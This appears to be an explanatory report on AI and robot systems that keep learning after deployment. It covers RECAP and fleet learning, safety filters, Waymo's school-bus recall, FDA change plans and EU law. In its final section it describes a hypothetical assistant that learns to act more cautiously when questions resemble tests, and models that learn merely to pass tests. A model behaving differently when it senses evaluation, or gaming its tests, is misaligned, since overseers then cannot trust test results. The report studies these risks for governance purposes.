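The robots known to learn from commercial work in 2026 mostly do so between software releases, whereas the X-15's controller learned during flight. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that makes general-purpose models for robots, describes how two businesses use its models. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack online orders in warehouses. When a robot gets stuck, a remote operator helps. Physical Intelligence trains later models on data from this work, and adding Weave's data halved how often operators had to help per load of laundry.

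In one recording, an Ultra robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. If that figure is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes.

Researchers have also built robot fleets whose shared model changes during the working day. The published examples are experiments in which staff stay nearby to watch the robots and tidy up after them.

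### How RECAP turns attempts into training data

Physical Intelligence makes vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Such models usually learn by copying people who operate the robot remotely. Copying alone seldom makes a robot reliable, because small mistakes compound. For example, if the robot grips a cup a centimetre off, the cup tilts. Tilted cups were rare in the demonstrations, so the robot's next movement is likely to be worse.

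In November 2025 the company published RECAP, a method in which the model first learns from demonstrations and the robot then practices the task (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π∗0.6*, 2025). During practice, an expert sometimes takes over when the robot goes wrong, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure.

The label doesn't show which movement caused the result. Physical Intelligence's blog post *π∗0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that can't fit the portafilter, the handle that holds the ground coffee, into an espresso machine. The mistake may have come much earlier, when the robot picked up the portafilter at the wrong angle.

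RECAP therefore trains a second model, the value function, to predict how long the robot still needs to finish. It gives a very poor score to situations that are likely to end in failure. An action's advantage measures whether things went better or worse than predicted:

advantage = time expected before − time expected after − time the action took

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs another 100 seconds to finish, and the robot spends 10 seconds picking up the portafilter. If the prediction is then 90 seconds, the advantage is 100 − 90 − 10 = 0. If the robot grasped the portafilter at a bad angle and the prediction is 130 seconds, the advantage is 100 − 130 − 10 = −40. The grasp gets the low score, even though the robot doesn't fail until later.

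The robot's model then trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with each action labeled positive or negative depending on whether its advantage was above a set threshold. During deployment, the software always gives the model the positive label to prompt better actions.

Human corrections always get the positive label too. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes experts always correct well, and say that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. An operator who habitually swung the arm too close to a colleague would teach the model to do the same.

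Each round of training starts from the original pre-trained checkpoint and uses all the data collected for the task so far. This stops odd changes in the weights from building up across rounds. Bad data, however, stay in the collection until somebody deletes them.

### Espresso, laundry and cardboard boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on making double espressos, folding laundry and assembling boxes, with time limits of 200 to 600 seconds. For espresso and the harder laundry task, adding practice on the robot more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90 per cent on every task except the harder laundry task.

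At a 90 per cent success rate, a café that sold 200 double espressos a day would still have 20 failures. Many failures may be harmless. In box assembly, most happened because the robot ran out of time. But a slow espresso and a spilled one both count as failures, so the rate alone is a poor measure of danger.

The robots also ran for long periods. One folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours, and another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. The paper reports that a robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, but the blog post gives the hours as 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, which would be 18 hours.

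More practice didn't always help immediately. In the easier laundry task, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without corrections, raised throughput by 50 per cent. In box assembly, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an expert ready to step in. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. Because RECAP retrains the model periodically, a factory could have kept using the old model until the one from the second round was ready.

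RECAP can also correct a specific error. The researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted only collar-up folds as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

### Learning on one robot and across 96

A later method moves part of the learning onto the robot. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a small network attached to a large frozen model. The small network trains on the robot, with hundreds of updates per second, and adjusts the large model's movements in the most delicate part of a task. The robot learned to plug in a network cable from 15 minutes of data, collected over two hours. The median attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the large model alone and 146 for people operating the robot remotely.

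This is online learning, and nobody could test hundreds of versions per second. Instead, the designers give the small network the large model's proposed movement as an input and penalise it during training for departing from that proposal. A large enough expected gain can outweigh the penalty, so it isn't a firm limit. The company suggests that robots could learn this way during deployment, but its published results come from four test tasks.

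Customers can now do some of the training themselves. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers upload data, adjust its models and run the adjusted models on their own robots.

Working with the robot maker AgiBot, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The robots all used one model and received updates as it kept training on their combined experience. The model's average success rate reached 95 per cent, typically after a few hours of robot work. Their paper, *Learning while Deploying*, criticises methods like RECAP as slow to adapt because they finish collecting data before retraining.

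*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 AgiBot robots that improved without new demonstrations or corrections. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the failure. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trains the shared model more often on what the robots did in those moments. Experts had already trained the starting model, and operators still labelled the results, watched for danger and reset the scene.

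The researchers tested the models on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 trials per task:

| Task | Robots in training | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 20.8% | 1.7% |

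With only eight robots, training lowered the success rate for both stool assembly and phone packing. When a 16-robot fleet trained equally on all its successes, without searching for similar moments, its success rate at packing phones fell from 79.2 to 64.2 per cent. Robots can therefore get worse even when they copy only successful attempts.

With 16 robots, less frequent updates worked better. Sending out new weights every 500 training steps gave 86.7 per cent success, compared with 75.0 per cent when they were sent every 100 steps, possibly because updating more often gave each version less time to gather experience. The conclusion of ByteDance's engineers that updates should be as frequent as possible evidently doesn't hold for every system.

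### Why trial and error is riskier with a body

A learning system has to try actions with uncertain results to discover better ways of doing something. A programmer can delete a bad edit made by Cursor's model, but a robot's bad movement could break someone's finger, and restoring an earlier checkpoint wouldn't undo the injury.

Amin and colleagues' robots mostly do what the model already favours, with some random variation and occasional human help. This limited exploration is safer than deliberately trying strange movements, but the robots may never find a solution very different from the one they started with.

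Even modest exploration can teach a robot a dangerous shortcut, because rewards for speed and success don't count near misses. Suppose a robot can save 2 seconds by reaching across a worker's hands, and it hits them once in 1,000 attempts. There is a 74 per cent chance that 300 attempts include no collision, in which case the robot would learn only that the shortcut is faster. Even if collisions appear in the data at the true rate, the penalty for each one would have to exceed 2,000 seconds of work before the careful route scored better on average. A rater could mark every close pass as a failure, but only if the rater notices it and has instructions to do so.

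Tests of ordinary length can't rule out rare injuries either. If nobody gets hurt in 120 trials, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the injury rate is below about 2.5 per cent. The 96-robot fleet made 9,834 attempts in one working day. If people had been within reach, even a rate of one injury in 10,000 attempts would have meant about one injury a day.

Sharing a model also spreads its faults to every robot that uses it. Each robot in that fleet made about 100 attempts that day. If an update caused a dangerous movement once in 1,000 attempts, two robots would make one about every five days, while the whole fleet would make ten a day. An operator can limit the damage by giving the update to two robots first, but would then have to wait at least several days before trusting it, which isn't possible if the fleet gets new weights every few minutes.

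### A speed limit that depends on distance

Engineers can put a separate program between the learned controller and the motors. This safety filter, or shield, checks each command and replaces any that would break a fixed rule. One simple rule limits how fast a robot may approach a person:

v ≤ 2d

Here v is the speed in metres per second and d is the distance in metres. At 0.5 metres the limit is 1 metre per second, so if the learned controller outputs a command of 1.5, the filter cuts it to 1. At 0.25 metres the limit is 0.5. If a robot always moves at the limit towards someone standing still, the distance between them halves about every third of a second but, in theory, never reaches zero.

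The filter is attractive for a system that updates itself because it doesn't depend on what the controller has learned. Engineers can test it once and keep it fixed while the controller's weights change. But it works only if the distance reading is accurate and the robot can slow down as fast as the rule requires.

If the sensor always overestimates distance by half a metre, it reads 1 metre when the person is 0.5 metres away, and the filter allows a speed of 2 metres per second. At contact, the sensor reads 0.5 metres and the filter still allows 1 metre per second. If the sensor doesn't detect the person, the filter sets no speed limit.

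*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, plans a path through it and has too little time to stop. A filter that relies on the same faulty estimate would approve the path, so the filter should have its own sensor.

The rule can fail if the robot brakes too slowly, even when the reading is perfect. A robot moving at 1 metre per second towards a person half a metre away covers 0.2 metres before it starts to slow if it needs 0.2 seconds to react. If it then slows by only 1 metre per second each second, it needs another 0.5 metres to stop. It has only 0.3 metres left, so it hits the person at about 0.6 metres per second.

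A better rule takes account of the delay, the braking and the sensor's error:

vt + v²/(2a) + e ≤ d

Here t is the reaction time, a is the braking rate, and e is the largest error expected in the distance. For the same robot, allowing 0.1 metres for error lowers the speed limit at half a metre from 1 to about 0.7 metres per second. This assumes the person stands still. If they may walk towards the robot, the rule also has to include the distance they could cover before it stops.

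The filter can also affect what the controller learns. If training rewards speed, the controller may learn to approach people as fast as possible and rely on the filter to brake, which makes every approach depend on the sensor being right. Counting each override as a fault in training would discourage this, much as Cursor stopped its model from producing broken commands by counting them as failures. Some tasks also have no simple safe action. Stopping is usually right for an arm that folds laundry, but it can be dangerous for a car on a freeway.

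### Waymo's school bus fault

Waymo's robotaxis collect data all day, but they receive their driving software in separate releases. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no known trouble of this kind until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove past the bus.

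Most of Waymo's fleet received the software release in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the fault in their software. Waymo counted 12 police citations linked to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo had retrained the prediction software on data from its fleet. The fault came in a software release, so no car learned it on the road. The case is good evidence of how a shared update spreads an error, but not of what happens when vehicles learn as they drive.

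Ordinary test driving could easily have missed the fault. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of driving would have about a 43 per cent chance of producing no citations. Incidents were more common than citations, but staged encounters with school buses would still be a much quicker test. The tests would also have to cover the whole car, since the new prediction method may have worked well until it was combined with the older feature.

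Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a company committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next regular update. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December, by which time every affected car had the new software. In the filing, Waymo cites "successful validation" but does not specify which tests it ran or what counted as passing. Waymo said it believed the cars now handled these encounters better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

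The school district in Austin, Texas, was not convinced. In a letter reported by The Robot Report, it counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, including one while a student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had told the district about the fix, though some of those may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the update, because the installation took 12 days.

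### After the fix

On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, this time after a human mistake. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The board had not yet determined the probable cause.

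Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, which lends some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers. But the software fix couldn't prevent a person from giving a wrong answer. A firm rule against moving while a stop arm is out might have kept the car stopped, though the car would have had to recognise the arm, and it had requested help with that.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) cites NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

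The agency's finding is worrying, but it doesn't show that the fix failed. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before 17 November, and the period afterwards may be much longer. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to 1.5. The later incidents may also have had other causes, as the one in January apparently did. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how often the vehicles encountered stopped school buses before and after it, and why each failure happened.

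Waymo has since issued two recalls before it had a permanent software fix ready. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a repair. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis that might drive into closed freeway construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). NHTSA noted that Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the meantime. Waymo loses business when it restricts driving, but doing so can protect people before engineers have a repair to test.

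## How American and European law treats products that change after sale

Waymo chose its own tests for the school bus fix and filed the recall only after every affected car had the new software. American makers of medical devices, by contrast, generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before releasing a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

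This rule suits a new battery better than a model that its maker retrains every few months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found that reviews of machine-learning devices authorised in 2024 took a median of 162 days. A company that retrained every three months and had to apply each time would usually file its next application before the FDA had answered the last one.

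### Permission for changes in advance

In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the federal device law, giving makers another route, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its planned changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes later without a new application. The plans are optional, as FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025).

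Under section 515C in the U.S. Code, the device must be safe and effective even if the maker never carries out the planned changes. A company therefore can't sell an alarm that falls short of that standard on the promise that it will improve as it learns.

Most AI devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, Section 515C also requires the maker of the new device to compare it with the version that the FDA originally examined.

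The FDA published *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. Both versions recommend a plan in three parts:

- In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change, how often it expects to release updates, whether they will install automatically and whether every device will get the same one.
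- In the modification protocol, it sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks, and how it will install an update and tell users.
- In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The guidance isn't binding, but a maker has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. The protocol should commit the maker to keeping the old version if an update fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, and the FDA can seize such devices or ask a court to stop the sales.

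At least one company has already updated a diagnostic program in this way. The plan for updating Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was part of its original authorisation. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated program had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The protocol excluded all test patients from the training data and required a check that the update performed no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

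Some hospital software is exempt from these requirements because Congress has excluded programs that give clinicians recommendations if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for them. The FDA therefore may not have examined a hospital's alarm, let alone its latest update.

### A plan for an intensive care alarm

Suppose a company sells an alarm that monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds when the patient becomes unstable. When regulators authorise it, the alarm catches 85 per cent of unstable episodes and gives two false alarms per patient per day. The FDA uses a similar example in its 2024 guidance, with letters in place of numbers.

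The plan allows the company only to retrain the model on new data from the same sensors, to reduce false alarms. A new version passes if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and the company can show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it catches at least 82 per cent of episodes.

A year later the company tests a retrained version on 400 episodes. It catches 336 of them, or 84 per cent, and false alarms fall to 1.5 a day. The version fails despite these results, because with so few episodes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80.4 to 87.6 per cent. If it had caught 84 per cent of 2,000 episodes, the range would have been 82.4 to 85.6 per cent, and the company could have released it.

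The company should set the number of episodes in the plan, because otherwise it could keep adding patients until it passed by chance. It also has to keep the test data away from the engineers who train the model. If they try 20 versions on the same patients and release the best, they may merely have found the one that suits those patients.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the one it replaces. If a company compared it only with the one it replaces, an alarm that originally caught 85 per cent of episodes could lose 3 percentage points at every update and still pass each time. After three updates it would catch only 76 per cent.

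Even with a careful plan like this, the alarm could learn the wrong thing, because a warning that helped a nurse keep the patient stable may be recorded as false, as in the blood pressure example.

The company can deal with this in the modification protocol, where the FDA expects it to justify its reference standard, the method for deciding what was wrong with each patient. For example, the company could ask intensive care doctors to review each case without knowing whether the alarm had sounded, and judge whether the patient was deteriorating before anyone intervened. Their judgements would be imperfect, but using them would be better than counting every prevented emergency as a false alarm.

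Suppose the retrained model can predict instability an hour before it begins. The alarm is better, but the company can't advertise the new ability under the plan, which has tests for detecting instability and none for predicting it. The company needs a new application. The August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change requires one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

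### Updates that install themselves

The FDA's guidance also covers updates that software makes without human review, including continuous learning. The agency will consider plans for such updates in light of each device's risks and benefits, and suggests that makers limit how far the updates can go. This is more open than the American approach in aviation, where learning in operation is still a research topic.

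Boundaries are easiest to check when little can change. Suppose the alarm may adjust its threshold to each hospital, but only to a whole number from 25 to 35. The company can test all 11 settings before sale, and the FDA can review the results. If the alarm may change a million weights, neither the company nor the FDA can check every possible version. The FDA would have to approve the procedure for producing new versions before seeing what it produces.

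Such a procedure would need an automatic test that can reject an update, and a sealed set of patient records for running the test. The company would have to replace those records from time to time, because selecting updates every night using the same patients would gradually favour versions that happen to suit those patients.

Local adaptation would leave each hospital with its own version of the alarm. The FDA asks makers to explain which local conditions justify a change and to keep the labelling accurate for each site. It also suggests, but does not require, that they consider whether they have criteria for a rollback.

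*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes an authorised plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". That seems right, because a maker can ask the FDA for permission to let a device learn by itself, but would first have to satisfy the agency about the limits on that learning.

### Why few devices have a plan

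*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan. The study also looked for four recommended elements: a list of changes, a protocol, a way to notify users and an impact assessment. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), 72 per cent of the plans had all four. The study examined public reporting, so the FDA may have seen elements in the other plans that the public can't.

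Other researchers have counted more plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 among 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 among radiology devices cleared in 2025. Their total of 50 is already more than Dabek and colleagues found over three years.

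Part of the confusion may come from the FDA's records. In the radiology study, the agency's database did not match the device summaries for 9 of 34 devices. The share of devices with a plan is therefore uncertain, but by every count most have none.

One reason is probably that the FDA didn't finalise its first guidance until December 2024, when many of these devices were already on sale. Nearly two-thirds of the radiology devices with plans got clearance in 2025, so use of these plans may be rising quickly.

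The study of 2024 devices suggests that makers may also be unsure how to put a plan into practice. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that the remaining barriers had not been identified.

Under the FDA's rules, a maker may have a few reasons to sell a device without a plan for later changes. If the FDA finds faults in a plan and the maker can't fix them, the agency may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan, and a company in a hurry to start selling will be tempted to withdraw it. Changing an authorised plan generally requires a new application. A maker that intends to freeze its model for years has no use for a plan, and makers can carry out minor changes without one.

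A maker also has to know in advance what it will want to change. It can predict that it will retrain its model on data from more patients, but it probably can't predict that a new kind of model will appear in two years and do the job better.

Public summaries give the least detail about what happens after an update. None of those in the radiology study described continuous performance monitoring or stated how much drift would trigger retraining. A hospital can learn from these summaries that the maker may change a device, but not what would cause the change. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has required the FDA to report on whether the agency needs new powers to oversee AI devices in use.

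An authorised plan doesn't settle who pays if an update harms a patient. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue under state law over a device that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an older one. Most AI devices reach the market through this kind of clearance. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked many such claims over high-risk devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. It is unclear whether manufacturers would have the same protection for a later version that the FDA had authorised only through a plan.

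### What the EU's AI Act requires of learning systems

European makers of medical devices also have a strong reason to freeze their models. If an update counts as a significant change, the device needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets its legal requirements. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, observe that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell a static model. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to the device rules. Freyer and colleagues welcome this, but point out that such plans can't accommodate open-ended learning.

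The AI Act, a 2024 European Union law covering AI across many sectors, already has a similar mechanism. It defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the word "may" means that frozen models are included too. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants and AI that performs safety functions in certain products. Most of these duties fall on the provider, normally the company that developed the system.

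Article 15 addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The rule fits the example of the two police districts well, because the forecast sent patrols to one district and then learned from what they found there.

It fits the hospital alarm less well. The alarm's warnings were correct, and the problem arose because doctors acted on them, so a provider could argue that no biased output had entered the data. The same article requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, which would be a better basis for a complaint. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its weights stay frozen and the provider releases a retrained version once a year.

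Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be.

The scope of the exemption depends on how much detail the provider must give. If it could write only that "the system will improve with use", almost any change would be exempt, but if it had to name the data, the tests and the pass marks, as in the alarm company's plan, a system that learned continuously might struggle to qualify. Regulators will probably want something closer to the detailed version, because the exemption requires the provider to determine changes in the system's performance as well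 as in the system itself, and it can hardly do that without stating what the performance will be.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, to check that it still complies. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* explains that the organisation using the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents to the provider. The provider must then inform the authorities and fix the fault.

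In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws regulate. The amendment also lets the Commission reduce the Act's requirements for medical devices where the device rules already give equivalent protection. According to Freyer and colleagues, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to do so.

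### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

Robot makers must comply with a more specific law sooner. Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which includes behaviour that changes through machine learning.

Before selling a machine designed to change its behaviour, the maker must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as it changes in the intended way. The machine's controls must keep it within its defined task and movement space. The maker must also set the limits of the safety functions in advance. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. People must be able to correct the machine at all times.

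An outside body has to assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. For example, if a robot uses a learned model to recognise people and stop the arm when they come close, the maker alone can't certify the model. If the learned model only chooses how to pick up a box, and a fixed filter with its own sensor stops the arm, this rule doesn't require an outside assessment. Makers therefore have a legal reason to keep learning out of the safety functions.

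The AI Act may add duties, depending on where the amended Act places machinery. Its high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, but apply to those in Section B only through their own sector's law. During the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers debated which treatment industrial machines should get. The placement determines which legal text a robot maker has to follow from August 2028, but the Machinery Regulation's rules on learning apply before then either way.

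### Who pays for what a product learns

The Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 governs products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product. Makers must compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the makers weren't careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect.

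To decide this, a court must consider the effect of a product's ability to continue learning after sale. According to one of the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose and guide courts in interpreting it, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. A manufacturer is therefore unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed its robot to do what it did.

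Under the 1985 rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. That defence would have helped makers of learning systems, which often develop faulty behaviour after sale. The new directive keeps the defence but withdraws it for defects caused by software, updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within the maker's control. A maker has control if it makes or authorises a change, or if it can supply updates itself or through someone else, so most makers of connected robots will have control for years after the sale.

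Another company can become liable if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market or into service. The directive uses the definition of "substantial" from product safety law where there is one. A recital adds that continuous learning can count as a substantial modification, and the law then treats the product as new at the moment of the change.

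The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the law makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

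### A robot sold in 2027

Suppose a supermarket buys a shelf-stocking robot in March 2027. Its arm learns from experience, and a fixed safety filter limits its speed near people. On 10 October 2028 the maker installs new weights, trained on data from its whole fleet, which make the robot faster. It has learned to reach across the aisle in front of customers instead of waiting for them to pass. On 14 June 2029 it breaks the wrist of a customer, Marta.

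The Machinery Regulation required the maker to assess the hazards of the robot and its intended learning before the sale. The assessment should have covered the shortcut of passing closer to people, because a robot rewarded for speed can foreseeably learn it. The maker also needed to test the filter at the speeds and distances the robot might reach after learning. Since the filter doesn't learn, the maker may not have needed an outside body to assess it.

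The AI Act's high-risk duties for products did not yet apply in March 2027. They had been in force for two months by the time of the update, but the Act generally exempts systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. A recital equates such a change with a substantial modification, which depends on what the provider foresaw in its original AI Act assessment, but this robot was never assessed under the Act. The maker could argue that new weights are not a new design, and the authorities could answer that no other part of the robot matters more to its behaviour.

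The maker will probably have to pay Marta. It installed the weights, so it was in control and can't argue that the defect appeared after the sale. Where national law allows it, the maker could try the directive's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but engineers already know that a reward for speed can teach a robot dangerous shortcuts.

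Marta has to show that the robot was defective, because an injury alone doesn't prove it. It would be strong evidence if the maker's records showed that the arm usually stayed 60 centimetres away from customers before the update and came within 20 afterwards. If the supermarket had ignored complaints about near misses, the maker would still owe Marta the full amount, but could try to recover part of it from the supermarket. A court could reduce the payment if she had carelessly put her hand in the robot's way.

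It is less clear who would be liable if the supermarket had retrained the robot on its own data. If it used a training service offered by the maker, like the one Physical Intelligence has opened to customers, the maker authorised the change and probably remains liable. If the supermarket bypassed the maker's controls, it may count as the new manufacturer, though it is debatable whether continuing to use a robot it already owned means putting a modified product into service. Marta could also sue the supermarket for negligence under national law.

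Her rights also depend on where she lives, because a directive takes effect through national laws. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. If her country missed that deadline, she might have to rely on the older rules.

The records she needs may disappear before she asks for them. She has three years to sue, counted from when she knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and who was liable. The minimum periods for keeping records differ widely:

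| Record | Minimum period | Earliest lawful deletion in Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs under the AI Act, if it applies | 6 months | December 2029 |
| Data on the robot's safety decisions | 1 year after collection | June 2030 |
| Versions of safety software | 5 years after upload | October 2033 |
| Technical documentation under the Machinery Regulation | 10 years after sale | March 2037 |

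If Marta waits until 2031 to go to court, the record of what the safety system did on the day of the accident may be gone. A court can order the maker to disclose only the evidence the maker still has. The court might then presume a defect because the case has become too difficult to prove, but she would be safer asking the maker to preserve the data soon after the accident.

An injured person may struggle to get even the records that survive. Under the Machinery Regulation, the data on safety decisions and the log of software versions exist "exclusively" to show the authorities that the machine complies, so a maker could argue that an injured person can't have them. The Product Liability Directive makes no such exception for relevant evidence, and a court would have to reconcile the two laws.

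The log also might not identify the version the arm was running when it hurt her. It covers safety software, and the maker could say that the arm's learned weights were never part of the safety system. If the robot had changed its own weights every night, nobody would have uploaded anything, so it is unclear whether the maker would have had to record those versions.

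## How to test a system that keeps changing

Suppose a supermarket's robot changes its own weights every night and one day breaks someone's wrist. No tester will have examined the version that caused the injury. A frozen model is easier to test. As long as its instructions and the software around it also stay the same, it gives each possible answer to a question with the same probability in June as in January. If it refuses 99 per cent of a set of requests for malware in January, a tester can expect about the same result from those requests in June.

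A test result from January can become less useful as people start asking different things, but the model is still the one the tester examined. The model changes only at the next release, and the developer knows that date in advance and can test again before it.

### What goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses its imaginary coding assistant to show how safety test results can go out of date. Suppose the assistant passes its tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have good reasons, so it learns to comply when users object. It may also learn to behave more cautiously when questions are formal and systematic, as they tend to be in tests. The original test results then no longer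 describe the assistant in use, even though nobody has attacked it.

A model card, the developer's document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results, goes out of date in the same way, and so do version names. "GPT-4-0613" refers to one release, but a model that learns from every conversation has no obvious point at which to get a new name.

Some laws also depend on a model's abilities staying the same. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that provisions of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a rough measure of ability. This measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities after release.

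The cause of an incident is also harder to find when a system keeps changing. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective steps to stop a model from discriminating by race, and a software company retrains it for the insurance industry. An insurance agent's everyday use then gradually teaches it to discriminate against clients. An investigator would need the weights from each stage to work out who caused the discrimination.

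More frequent testing may not help if a model learns from its test conversations, because it may just learn to pass the tests. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan also warns of this. A developer can avoid this problem by switching off learning during the test and keeping the questions and scores out of later training data.

### Safety training that wears off

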